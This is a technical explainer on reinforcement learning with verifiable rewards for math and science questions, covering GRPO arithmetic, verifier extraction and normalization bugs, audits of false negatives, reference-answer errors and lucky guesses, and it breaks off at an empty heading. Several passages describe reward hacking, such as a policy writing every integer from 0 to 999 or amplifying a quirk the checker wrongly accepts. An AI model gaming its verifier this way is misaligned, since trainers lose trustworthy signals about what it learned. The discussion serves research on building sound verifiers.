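# Reinforcement learning for reasoning on questions with short answers: how answer-matching rewards are built and where they leak

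## How models are trained on questions with short answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains large language models to reason using questions with known answers. The model attempts a question, a program compares its final answer with the known one, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the matching ones more likely. Most of the questions come from mathematics contests and science exams, where the answer is a number, a formula or a letter that a program can check with very little computation. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on errors in the checking programs, reports that most open reasoning models now rely on this method.

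The *policy* is the language model being trained. A *rollout* is one complete response that the policy samples for a question, and it usually contains a *chain of thought*, the reasoning text before the final answer. The *reference answer* is the answer stored with the question. The *verifier* is the program, or sometimes a second language model, that checks whether a response matches the reference answer. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer.

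The older way to train language models with reinforcement learning relies on human preferences. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version: people mark which of two responses they prefer, a reward model learns to predict those preferences, and its score becomes the reward. RLVR replaces the reward model with an answer key. How well this works depends a good deal on the kind of answers in the key.

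### What the answers look like

Answers to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are among the easiest to check automatically because each is an integer from 0 to 999. The contest is open to high scorers in an earlier round and has 15 problems in three hours. The exam has two versions each year, so *TeamTR* (2026), like most work that uses AIME as a test, counts 30 questions per year and grades them by exact match.

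The earlier round, the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), has five answer options for each question. The version common in AI research omits them. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) lists its AMC 2023 set as 40 problems with integer answers, so the policy has to produce a number rather than pick a letter.

MATH is much larger. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, describes it as 12,500 problems from the AMC, the AIME and similar contests, with worked solutions that put the final answer in a box. The boxed answer can be an integer, a fraction or an algebraic expression. Researchers often train on the official training split of 7,500 problems and test on 500 others, known as MATH-500, as *SVR* (2026) does.

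Answers to problems from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) are harder to verify. MathArena, a platform for testing models on recent contests, released a February 2026 set of 33 problems after removing those that ask for a proof or a construction. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents that uses this set as a test, notes that the reference answers are frequently fractions, radicals or symbolic constants. The same quantity can then be written correctly in many ways, so comparing strings of characters isn't enough.

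GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each question has one correct option and three wrong ones, called *distractors*, and the model answers with a letter.

Training sets tend to use questions whose answers are easy to compare, and some researchers rewrite questions to get such answers. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, took contest problems from the web and converted awkward answers into integers. Where the answer had the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, a language model changed the question to ask for $a+b+c$. The resulting dataset, DAPO-Math-17K, has about 17,000 questions, and *Prune as You Generate* (2026) describes it as commonly used. The conversion loses a little information, since $(1+\sqrt{5})/2$ and $(3+\sqrt{3})/2$ both become 8. A policy that derived the wrong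 expression could therefore still give the right integer.

DeepScaleR, a set of roughly 40,000 competition problems, keeps more varied answers, so the verifier has to handle that variety. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trains on it, extracts the boxed expression and checks for a numeric or symbolic match using the algebra library SymPy.

### One step of training

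Suppose the question is how many positive divisors 360 has. The reference answer is 24.

The trainer gives the policy this question eight times, with an instruction to put the final answer in a box. (For the AIME, the MathArena prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) also specifies that the answer is an integer between 0 and 999.) A language model picks each token, a word or piece of a word, at random from a probability distribution, so the eight rollouts differ. A short program then extracts the boxed answer from each one. Suppose the answers are 24, 12, 24, 23, 12, 6, 18 and 12. The 23 could come from a rollout that left out 360 itself, and the 12s from rollouts that dropped the prime factor 5.

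The verifier compares each of these with 24 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The rest of the rollout doesn't affect the reward, so a careful argument with a mistake in its last line gets 0, just as gibberish would.

To turn those eight rewards into a change in the model, most current systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. GRPO first converts each reward into an *advantage*, which measures how much better a rollout scored than its group:

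$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards across all $G$ rollouts in the group. With two correct out of eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The eight advantages add up to zero. (Some software libraries compute the standard deviation with $G-1$ in place of $G$, which would give +1.62 and −0.54, but the difference is not substantive.) DAPO uses rewards of +1 and −1 where others use 1 and 0, but the advantages are the same because the normalization removes the offset and scale of the rewards.

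Then comes the update. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, and the algorithm changes the model's weights to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. For each token it maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. The clipping keeps any single update small. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a rewarded token that started at a probability of 1% brings no further gain once it has reached 1.2%. The original GRPO also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, and it divides each rollout's contribution by its length, a detail that affects how long responses become. DAPO drops the drift penalty, on the grounds that a model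 learning long chains of thought has to move far from its starting point anyway.

This is a coarse way to assign credit. The two rollouts that reached 24 may each contain a wrong turn and a recovery, and GRPO reinforces the wrong turn along with everything else. The method still works because, averaged over many groups, tokens that tend to appear in successful rollouts get more positive advantage than tokens that don't.

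The strength of the push depends on how the group splits. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards the update from one question (leaving clipping and the drift penalty aside) is exactly

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

with $k$ the number of correct rollouts. The terms $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average directions in which one would change the weights to make the correct and the incorrect rollouts more likely. So the direction of the update is "toward the correct ones, away from the others", and the multiplier $\sigma$ is the same standard deviation that sits in the denominator of the advantage. For groups of eight the formulas give:

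| Correct rollouts (of 8) | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Multiplier σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

In the top and bottom rows, where all eight rollouts are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by it. Getting no signal seems acceptable when all the rollouts are right, since there is little left to learn. It is more of a problem when they are all wrong, because trainers would most like the policy to learn from questions it can't yet solve, and those questions contribute nothing until a rollout succeeds.

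Silent groups, in which the sampled answers are all right or all wrong, are common. If the policy solves a question with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers is silent with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a group of eight, that is less than 1% when the policy solves the question half the time, but about 66% when it solves it 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to recorded solve rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset and calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be silent.

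DAPO deals with this by discarding unanimous groups and sampling more questions until the batch is full. When its techniques were added one at a time, this filter came last and raised the AIME 2024 score from 42% to 50%, the largest single gain. Each technique's gain depends on the order in which they are added, so the eight points measure the filter's effect only when the other techniques are already in place.

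### Where the recipe came from

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO as a less computationally demanding substitute for proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm at the time. PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how well a response is going. GRPO drops that network and compares each response's reward with the group's average instead. GRPO is now usually used with answer-matching rewards, but the rewards in *DeepSeekMath* came from a learned reward model rather than a rule that compared answers. Training on about 144,000 questions with 64 rollouts each raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH from 46.8% to 51.7%.

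The name RLVR came later that year with *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant. It used the opposite combination, with a verification function in place of the reward model but PPO as the algorithm. A correct response earned 10 points and an incorrect one 0. The roughly 30,000 training prompts included 7,500 from MATH and 7,473 grade-school word problems from GSM8K. The rest tested whether the model followed explicit instructions, which a program can also check. At 8 billion parameters, scores rose modestly, from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH and from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K. In Tulu 3's experiments, the verified reward worked better alone than with the reward model's score added.

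Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, combined GRPO with rule-based checking on a far larger scale. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked examples. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, for a total of more than five million rollouts.

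The reward was the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, with equal weight. The accuracy reward came from checking the final answer against the reference or, for programming problems, from running the code on test cases. The policy earned the format reward by enclosing its reasoning in designated tags. The reasoning data included 26,000 mathematics questions with a number, expression or equation as the answer, and 22,000 science questions with four to eight options. The team left out proofs because they were too difficult to check automatically.

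The DeepSeek team said it avoided learned reward models for reasoning because, in its experience, they are susceptible to *reward hacking* during large-scale training, meaning that the policy finds ways to score well that the designers never intended. It added that retraining the reward model to keep up takes computing power and complicates the process. The team gave an example from another part of the project, where it trained against a reward model for helpfulness and the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. This example supports the decision only by analogy, because that reward model predicted human preferences and didn't grade mathematics. DeepSeek's own 2024 work had also made progress in mathematics with a learned reward, but that run was much smaller, and hacking tends to get worse the longer a policy trains against a flawed score.

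The paper became famous for two curves, which show accuracy and response length rising during training. On AIME 2024, R1-Zero's *pass@1*, the chance that one sampled answer is correct, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote over several samples raised accuracy to 86.7%. Although the reward did not favor length or second thoughts, the average response grew steadily longer, until the model was using hundreds to thousands of tokens per question, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent.

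At step 8,200 of R1-Zero's training, the team doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and the DeepSeek-R1 paper reports that accuracy and response length both jumped as a result. The model learned to use the extra length without being told to, but the paper's description of the growth in thinking time as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation" is a bit strong, because the team set the limit. R1-Zero's text was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the released DeepSeek-R1 went through further stages of training to fix that.

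### What happens when the verdict is wrong

Everything so far assumes that a reward of 1 means a correct answer, but verifiers make two kinds of mistake. A *false negative* is a correct final answer that the verifier rejects. For example, if the reference is 1/2 and the policy writes 0.5, a program that compares characters finds no match. A *false positive* is a wrong final answer that the verifier accepts. Gupta and Joshi mention a checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger, so it would accept 12,346 when the reference is 12,345. A correct answer reached through bad reasoning is neither kind of mistake, because an outcome reward depends only on the final answer.

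Reward hacking can occur when a policy learns to produce false positives. For example, if a verifier for AIME questions searched the whole response for the reference answer instead of checking only the box, a policy could earn full marks on every question by writing out every integer from 0 to 999. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes a similar case on a logic benchmark. The task was to find a general rule, but the checker tested only the labels the rule was supposed to predict, so models trained with RLVR listed the labels instead of giving a rule.

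Training makes these errors grow because the advantage formula contains only the verifier's verdicts, with no term for whether an answer is true. GRPO "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts" (Gupta and Joshi), raising the probability of acceptance equally well whether the verifier accepts for a good reason or a bad one.

The table for groups of eight shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a question is too hard and all eight rollouts are wrong. With a perfect verifier, every advantage is zero and the question doesn't change the policy. If the verifier wrongly accepts one rollout, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, and the other seven get −0.38. The update then pushes the policy toward a wrong answer and toward whatever in the response led the verifier to accept it.

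A verifier error can build on itself only if the policy can repeat the behavior that triggers it. Random errors don't consistently reward any particular behavior. But suppose the verifier accepts any response with some odd feature, and 1% of rollouts have it. In groups of 16, about one group in seven will contain at least one such rollout. If the other 15 rollouts are wrong, the accepted one gets an advantage of almost +3.9. The update makes the feature slightly more common, so more groups contain it and the next update reinforces it again.

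The same arithmetic applies to false negatives, with the sign reversed. Suppose four of eight rollouts solve a problem whose answer is 1/2, and two of them write it as 0.5. A character-matching verifier accepts two rollouts and rejects six, so the two correct decimals get an advantage of −0.58, the same as the four wrong answers. This pushes the policy toward writing fractions, which is mostly harmless, but it also makes half of the group's sound reasoning less likely. If all four had written 0.5, the verifier would have rejected all eight rollouts, and the group would have provided no training signal.

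A false positive that the policy can trigger reliably is harder to undo. Once every rollout in a group has the feature that gets answers accepted, all the rewards are 1 and all the advantages are 0. The training reward is then at its maximum, and GRPO has no signal to move the policy back.

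## Checking a numeric or symbolic answer

Suppose a question asks for the probability that two dice show a total divisible by 3. Twelve of the 36 outcomes qualify, so a policy might well output 12/36, while the reference answer is 1/3. A person would mark this correct, but a rule-based verifier, an ordinary program with no language model in it, has to extract the answer from the response, normalize it (rewrite it in a standard form) and then compare it with the reference.

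ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils* is short enough to read in full. ModelScope, Alibaba's platform for open models, adapted it from the official evaluation script for the Qwen2.5-Math models. Answer-checking code is often adapted from earlier scripts, so a quirk in one script can easily turn up in others. A grading script hosted on Hugging Face also adapts the Qwen one, and another at Imperial College London opens with a comment that its logic is "largely copied" from the original MATH release.

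### Extracting the answer

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses the simplest arrangement. The policy has to put its final answer between two answer tags, and the verifier checks whether the text between them is identical to the reference. If the reference is 1/3, an answer of 12/36 gets no reward. Exact matching works well when every answer can be written in only one way, which is a big part of why integer answers are appealing.

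The ModelScope code is less strict about format. It takes the last box in the response. If there is no box, it looks for the phrase "the answer is" (or the Chinese equivalent) and takes the rest of that line. If that fails too, it takes the last number in the response. So if the policy omits the box and ends with "the probability is 12/36", the extracted answer is 36.

The code also runs the reference answer through the same function. A reference stored as 1/3 without a box becomes 3. A response with the correct answer 12/36 in a box then fails, while a response that ends in the wrong answer 2/3 without a box passes, because the code turns that into 3 as well. Integer references are unaffected, but fractions need to be boxed.

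The code can miss a correctly boxed answer because it searches for the word "boxed" and keeps whatever follows the last occurrence. If the policy boxes 1/3 and then adds "the boxed answer is in lowest terms", the code extracts the end of that sentence instead of 1/3. Gupta and Joshi report that the choice of extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH by up to 10 points.

### Normalizing it

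Once both answers have been extracted from their boxes, the code removes newlines, trailing periods, dollar signs, percent signs and spaces. It also turns number words into digits, drops a leading "x =" and standardizes variant commands in LaTeX, the typesetting language in which models usually write mathematics. The policy's 12/36 becomes `\frac{12}{36}` and the reference becomes `\frac{1}{3}`. The code doesn't reduce fractions at this stage, so these are still different strings.

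The code removes units by deleting words on a long list, which includes "cm", "hour", "apple" and "monkey" and comes mainly from an older set of word problems. It deletes a unit only if a space or symbol separates it from the number, so "5 cm" becomes 5, but "5cm" is unchanged and is marked wrong when the reference is 5. The list also contains single letters such as m, s and t, which are common variable names. If the reference is m+2, the code deletes the m as if it stood for meters and leaves +2, so a response of 2 is marked correct.

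### Comparing it with the reference

The code starts with the fastest test, which checks whether the two strings are identical, and ours aren't. It then tries to read both as ordinary numbers, which fails because of the fraction command. The checks for intervals, matrices and equations don't apply here, so it passes both strings to the algebra library SymPy. If SymPy can parse them, it subtracts one from the other and simplifies the result to 0, and the policy gets its reward.

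When parsing fails, the code falls back on the original text. It can't subtract one piece of text from another, so it marks the answers as different. The resulting reward is 0, the same as for a wrong answer, so the training process can't distinguish the two cases.

Some verifiers do no symbolic algebra. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), the rule for MATH normalizes the LaTeX and accepts numerical equality only when both answers are plain numbers. The paper acknowledges that the rule misses some equivalent forms, presumably including 12/36.

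Numerical comparison needs some margin for rounding, since a policy might write 0.33333 for 1/3. The ModelScope code treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%. It also accepts the reference multiplied or divided by 100, so that 50% and 0.5 can match, which means it accepts 300 when the reference is 3.

My favorite example of a false positive here involves coordinates.

The code strips the outer parentheses from the point (1,2) and then treats the comma as a thousands separator. This turns the point into the number 12, so a response of 12 passes.

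Other verifiers use different tolerances. HKUST-NLP's *(Math) Evalution* defaults to a relative tolerance of one in a billion, which is strict enough to reject 0.333333 for 1/3. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier* has a default rounding setting of 6. Unlike rounding to a fixed number of decimal places, a relative tolerance allows larger absolute errors as the numbers grow.

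### Xin's audit of four configurations

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured how often such failures occur for different kinds of answers. Xin started with 4,990 distinct reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic and the rest from GSM8K, MATH and Big-Math, and rewrote each one in ways that can't change its mathematical meaning, such as adding a period at the end or multiplying the top and bottom of a fraction by the same number. Any rejection of such a rewrite is a false negative, so nobody has to judge individual cases. Xin also made alterations that do change the meaning, such as adding 1, and counted a false positive whenever a verifier accepted one. The audit used 43 alterations in 14 categories and produced 307,420 verdicts.

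Two of the four configurations come from Math-Verify, a widely used Hugging Face library. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how Hugging Face used it to re-score all 3,751 models on its public leaderboard. Math-Verify's default configuration looks for LaTeX, and the other looks for plain expressions. The third verifier is a string normalizer derived from DeepSeek-Math. The fourth, much like the ModelScope code, tries an exact match, then a numerical match within 1 in 10,000, then SymPy.

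| Configuration | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Without synthetic answers | Share of failures from whitespace and punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normalizer | 95.2% | 87.8% | 50.3% |
| Three-step cascade | 87.3% | 88.3% | 17.5% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 84.1% | 93.0% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 57.5% | 74.1% |

Whitespace and punctuation are the main cause of failure in three of the four. Math-Verify's default configuration rejected 37% of the rewrites in that category, and it sometimes accepted an expression but rejected the same expression followed by a period. Earlier work blamed the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. Stray periods and newlines are much easier to fix than LaTeX parsing, and the ModelScope code removes both characters in two lines.

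The cascade accepted every equivalent answer it judged, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites. More than half of those were unreduced fractions like 12/36. Math-Verify's default configuration accepted all 2,062 cases in that category and the cascade returned no verdict on any of them, so whether such an answer earns a reward depends on which library the trainer uses.

These percentages are averages over Xin's rewrites, and about two thirds of the rewrites tested on Math-Verify's plain-expression configuration were changes to whitespace or punctuation. Models don't put stray periods or newlines in two thirds of their answers, so the 53.8% doesn't mean that a trainer using that configuration would lose nearly half of all correct responses. Xin makes the same caveat. Xin also says that the ranking survives when the synthetic answers are left out, but the top two trade places and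 the gap between best and worst shrinks from 41 points to 31. The finding that configurations disagree holds up well. Math-Verify's two configurations gave different verdicts on 49.9% of equivalent pairs, and papers rarely report which one they used.

The audit also found the false positive mentioned earlier, where the cascade accepts large numbers that are off by one. This happens because the tolerance is relative. One ten-thousandth of 10,000 is 1, so 10,001 falls just inside the margin. The cascade rejected every off-by-one answer below 10,000 and accepted all 206 from 10,000 up. The other three configurations accepted no off-by-one answers at any size.

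AIME answers are too small to trigger this. At 999, the largest possible answer, the margin is only about 0.1, so 998 is still marked wrong. The allowance for percentages in the ModelScope code can still accept a wrong AIME answer, because 3 and 300 are both possible answers. Training sets with larger integers are exposed to both problems. Comparing exactly whenever both answers are integers would fix them without affecting rounded decimals.

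### How often verifiers reject correct responses

Xin's rewrites show which forms cause problems, but estimating how much reward a policy loses requires real model responses. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets and collected responses from several models. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge whether each response agreed with the reference answer. On 1,000 examples, its labels closely matched those of human annotators.

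They report precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of accepted responses that are correct, so it falls when there are false positives. *Recall* is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, so it falls when there are false negatives. For responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong reasoning model, precision was at least 0.99 for all three verifiers on all four mathematics sets. Recall was lower:

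| Verifier | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The paper's headline figure, an average recall of 86%, is for the verifier from the training framework verl. The other two verifiers are also free and average 92% and 93% in mathematics, so switching to either can cut false negatives roughly in half.

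The near-perfect precision shows that false positives like the strange ones above were rare. Few models answer 12 when the question asks for a point, at least before training rewards them for it. However, the responses came from a model that hadn't trained against these verifiers, so a policy that does might still learn to exploit one.

Some of the rejected answers are equivalent to the reference, but recognizing this requires real mathematics. In one case the reference was the binomial coefficient $C_n^4$ and the model wrote $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$. In another, the question asked for an angle, and the model answered 45° where the reference was $\pi/4$. A program given only the two answers can't determine that the question was about an angle.

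Recall also fell as the models got stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to stronger models solving hard questions that weaker ones can't, since the answers to those questions tend to be more complicated. This is a problem for training because the verifier makes most of its mistakes on the questions that a good policy has the most to learn from.

In general science (the last column), the verifiers missed between 42% and 65% of correct responses. The questions come from WebInstruct-Verified, which covers fields such as physics and finance. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows what checking such answers can involve. Its human annotators treated NaCl and sodium chloride as the same answer, accepted Latin and common names in biology, and checked unit conversions in physics. Algebra software can confirm that $16 \times 10^5$ equals $1.6 \times 10^6$, but not that NaCl and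 sodium chloride are the same compound.

False negatives also cluster by question. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between verifier failures across eight rollouts for the same question, though part of this may reflect how hard the question is. Clustering makes sense because a policy tends to write its answer to a given question the same way each time, so a single form that the verifier can't parse can leave the whole group without a reward.

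### What repairing false negatives did for training

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, sampled four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems in Big-Math and kept the 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer but failed the Prime Verifier, a popular rule-based checker. Two language models then reviewed each response and agreed that 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found that 199 were correct.

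The abstract reports that the verifier wrongly rejected over 38% of model-generated responses, but that figure is the share of rejected responses that were correct. If the verifier accepted most of the rest of the roughly one million responses, it missed roughly 10% of correct ones, in line with the recall figures in mathematics from Huang and colleagues.

The most common cause of correct responses being rejected was ordinary language in the response or the reference, followed by formatting and then by differences in notation, such as an interval against an inequality. The rate of these errors was highest in a collection of Chinese school mathematics problems, where more than half of the rejected responses were correct.

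The team then trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models with GRPO on 5,000 hard questions and reviewed the verdicts afterwards. By the end of training, about half of the questions had produced at least one false negative. The effect on silent groups was largest early in training, when the Prime Verifier found no correct rollout for 50% of questions and the reviewing models found none for only 35%. So for roughly one question in seven, the policy had produced at least one correct rollout but received no reward for it.

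The repair, TinyV, is a small language model that takes a second look at whatever the Prime Verifier rejects. It added about 6% to the cost of training. For this comparison the researchers chose 5,000 training questions that were known to produce false negatives, and the results were as follows:

| Base model and verifier | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
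| Qwen2.5-7B, Prime Verifier | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Prime Verifier | 62.7% | 79.8% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV | 69.1% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |

The averages rose by nearly 3 points, but most of the gain (about 95% for Qwen2.5-7B) comes from HardVerify-Math, a test that the same team built from 250 questions with hard-to-check answers. On the other tests, some scores rose slightly and others fell slightly, and the drop on the AMC is one problem out of 83. The team also selected the training questions for false negatives, so a typical training set would probably benefit less. The experiment is decent evidence that false negatives slow learning on questions with hard-to-check answers, but weak evidence that fixing them makes a model better at mathematics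 in general.

### Choosing questions with answers that are easy to check

Trainers can also change the questions instead of the verifier. *DAPO* rewrites questions so that their answers are integers. In the paper's example, the original question asks for the smallest possible $x$ given that $x^2 + y^2 - 22x - 16y + 113 = 0$, and the reference answer is $11 - 2\sqrt{6}$. The rewritten question states that the answer has the form $k - m\sqrt{n}$ and asks for $k + m + n$, which is 19.

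The reference answer in this example is wrong. Completing the square gives $(x-11)^2 + (y-8)^2 = 72$, a circle with radius $\sqrt{72} = 6\sqrt{2}$, so the smallest $x$ is $11 - 6\sqrt{2}$. The paper gives $11 - 2\sqrt{6}$, with the 2 and the 6 swapped. The new question asks only for the sum, which is 19 either way, so a policy that solves the problem correctly still gets its reward by luck.

The rewritten question also fails to require the square root to be in simplest form. A policy could correctly write the answer as $11 - \sqrt{72}$, take $m = 1$ and $n = 72$, and get 84. Another question in the paper similarly gives the form of the answer as $k/m$ and asks for $k + m$, without specifying lowest terms. In our dice question, that wording would turn 1/3 into 4 and 12/36 into 48. A good verifier could have recognized the two fractions as equal before the conversion, but no verifier can match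 48 to 4 afterward. The AIME avoids this problem by stating that the numerator and denominator are relatively prime.

Rewriting also gives something away, since the policy now knows that the answer contains a square root.

A blunter approach is to drop every question whose answer isn't already an integer, including those whose natural answer is a formula, an interval or a function. *ReDiPPO* (2026) trains only on the integer-answer problems in DeepMath-103K, which number 40,188 out of roughly 103,000.

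Filtering out proofs, as in DeepSeek's R1 training data, means the policy never gets a reward for an argument as such. Filtering out multi-part answers avoids deciding whether two roots out of three deserve credit, but it also removes practice at finding every solution. Filtering out answers with units removes much of physics, where converting units correctly is part of the problem.

Xu and colleagues have some evidence that such filtering can hurt performance. They trained the same two models on 5,000 questions from DeepScaleR, which they describe as having easily verifiable answers. These models scored 53.0% and 55.8% on HardVerify-Math, about 6 to 7 points below the models trained on Big-Math with the same Prime Verifier. Questions with messier answers therefore seem to have been better preparation for a test with messy answers, even though many correct responses went unrewarded. The two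 training sets differ in other ways, and half of the test comes from Big-Math, so answer format may not explain the whole gap. On the AMC, however, the Qwen2.5-Math-7B model trained on DeepScaleR did best of all.

### Errors in the reference answers

Even a perfect comparison gives the wrong verdict if the reference answer is wrong. Audits find such errors in most of the datasets examined, usually at a rate of a few percent.

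*KisMATH* (2025) sampled 1,000 problems at random from the GSM8K test set and checked those where OpenAI's o3 model disagreed with the reference answer. Eleven reference answers were wrong and nine questions were ambiguous, 2% in total. This check misses any errors that o3 shares with the answer key, so 2% is a minimum. The problems are grade-school level, and answer keys for harder problems are presumably more difficult to get right.

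A single clean-up doesn't catch every bad question either. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used statistical signals to pick out suspicious GSM8K questions for an expert in mathematics assessment, who found 16 invalid questions that an earlier revision of the dataset had missed. A common error was to treat percentage growth or depreciation as linear, which makes the official solution wrong.

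For mathematics benchmarks more broadly, *ASyMOB* (2025) cites earlier work that puts labeling and formatting errors at up to 5–10%. One of its examples comes from OlympiadBench, where the worked solution correctly ends in $y = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{x}$ but the stored answer is "$\frac{1}{2}, \sqrt{x}$", with a stray comma. A rule-based verifier would reject every correct response to that question, even with a better algebra library.

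When a correct answer is marked wrong, it can be hard to tell whether the reference or the comparison is at fault. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that needed wrong labels for an experiment and made them from model answers that had been marked wrong. On inspection, 16.4% of these answers turned out to be correct. They had been marked wrong because the reference was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

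A wrong reference answer can cause both kinds of error on the same question, since the verifier rejects the right answer and accepts the wrong one. The effect on GRPO depends on whether the policy ever produces that wrong answer. If the reference has a typo that no rollout reproduces, every reward is 0 and the question provides no training signal. If the reference reflects a natural mistake, such as treating compound growth as linear, some rollouts will probably make it too, and the update will favor them over the rollouts that got the problem right.

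## Multiple-choice questions and lucky guesses

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these comparison problems. Suppose the dice question offers (A) 1/4, (B) 1/3, (C) 5/12 and (D) 1/2. The policy puts a B in the box and the verifier compares one letter with another, so it doesn't matter whether the working ended in 12/36 or 1/3. The same few lines of code work for questions in medicine or law, where algebra software is no help.

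Requiring the option's text as well as its letter brings back the problems of matching text. In *Nemotron-CrossThink*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mostly multiple-choice data. The model averaged 54.5% on seven tests when the answer was the letter alone, and 53.3% when it had to give both the letter and the text. They attribute the drop to exact matching, which rejects a response that picks the right option but rewords it.

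A model can also easily guess the right letter by chance. Identifying the correct option out of four takes two bits of information, compared with about ten for an integer from 0 to 999.

### Eight blind guesses

If each of the policy's eight rollouts picks one of $n$ answers at random, the chance that at least one earns a reward is $1-(1-1/n)^8$.

| Answer format | One guess is right | At least one of eight is right |
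|---|---|---|
| 2 options | 0.50 | 0.996 |
| 4 options | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 5 options | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 10 options | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Choose the 2 correct statements out of 6 | 0.067 | 0.42 |
| Integer from 0 to 999 | 0.001 | 0.008 |

The six-statement row shows a format from *Proof2Hybrid* (2025), which uses it to test models on mathematics that normally requires proofs. There are 15 ways to choose two statements out of six, so guessing correctly is harder than on an ordinary ten-option question. The integer row slightly understates the chance of a lucky guess, because a guesser can favor small numbers or numbers that appear in the question. ByteDance's *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) describes BeyondAIME, a test whose designers ruled out such answers.

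If the model can't solve an AIME question, all eight rollouts would almost always fail and GRPO would leave the policy unchanged. But when a question it can't solve has four options, nine groups in ten contain at least one lucky guess. A single lucky guess among eight gets an advantage of about +2.65, the same as a lone false positive. Two lucky guesses are slightly more likely than one, and each gets +1.73. A better verifier wouldn't help, because the final answer is correct.

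It is less clear how much harm these lucky guesses do. If the chosen letter is unrelated to the reasoning before it, no style of reasoning earns more reward on average than any other, and the updates cancel out over many questions. The guesses still add noise, which the usual filters don't remove. DAPO's filter drops only groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, so it would keep 90% of these guessed groups, just as it keeps groups from questions the policy can partly solve.

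Lucky guesses also reduce the credit given to rollouts that work out the answer. Suppose two of eight rollouts work it out and the other six guess. If every guess is wrong, the two correct rollouts get +1.73 each. If one guess is right, all three correct rollouts get +1.29 each.

### Elimination

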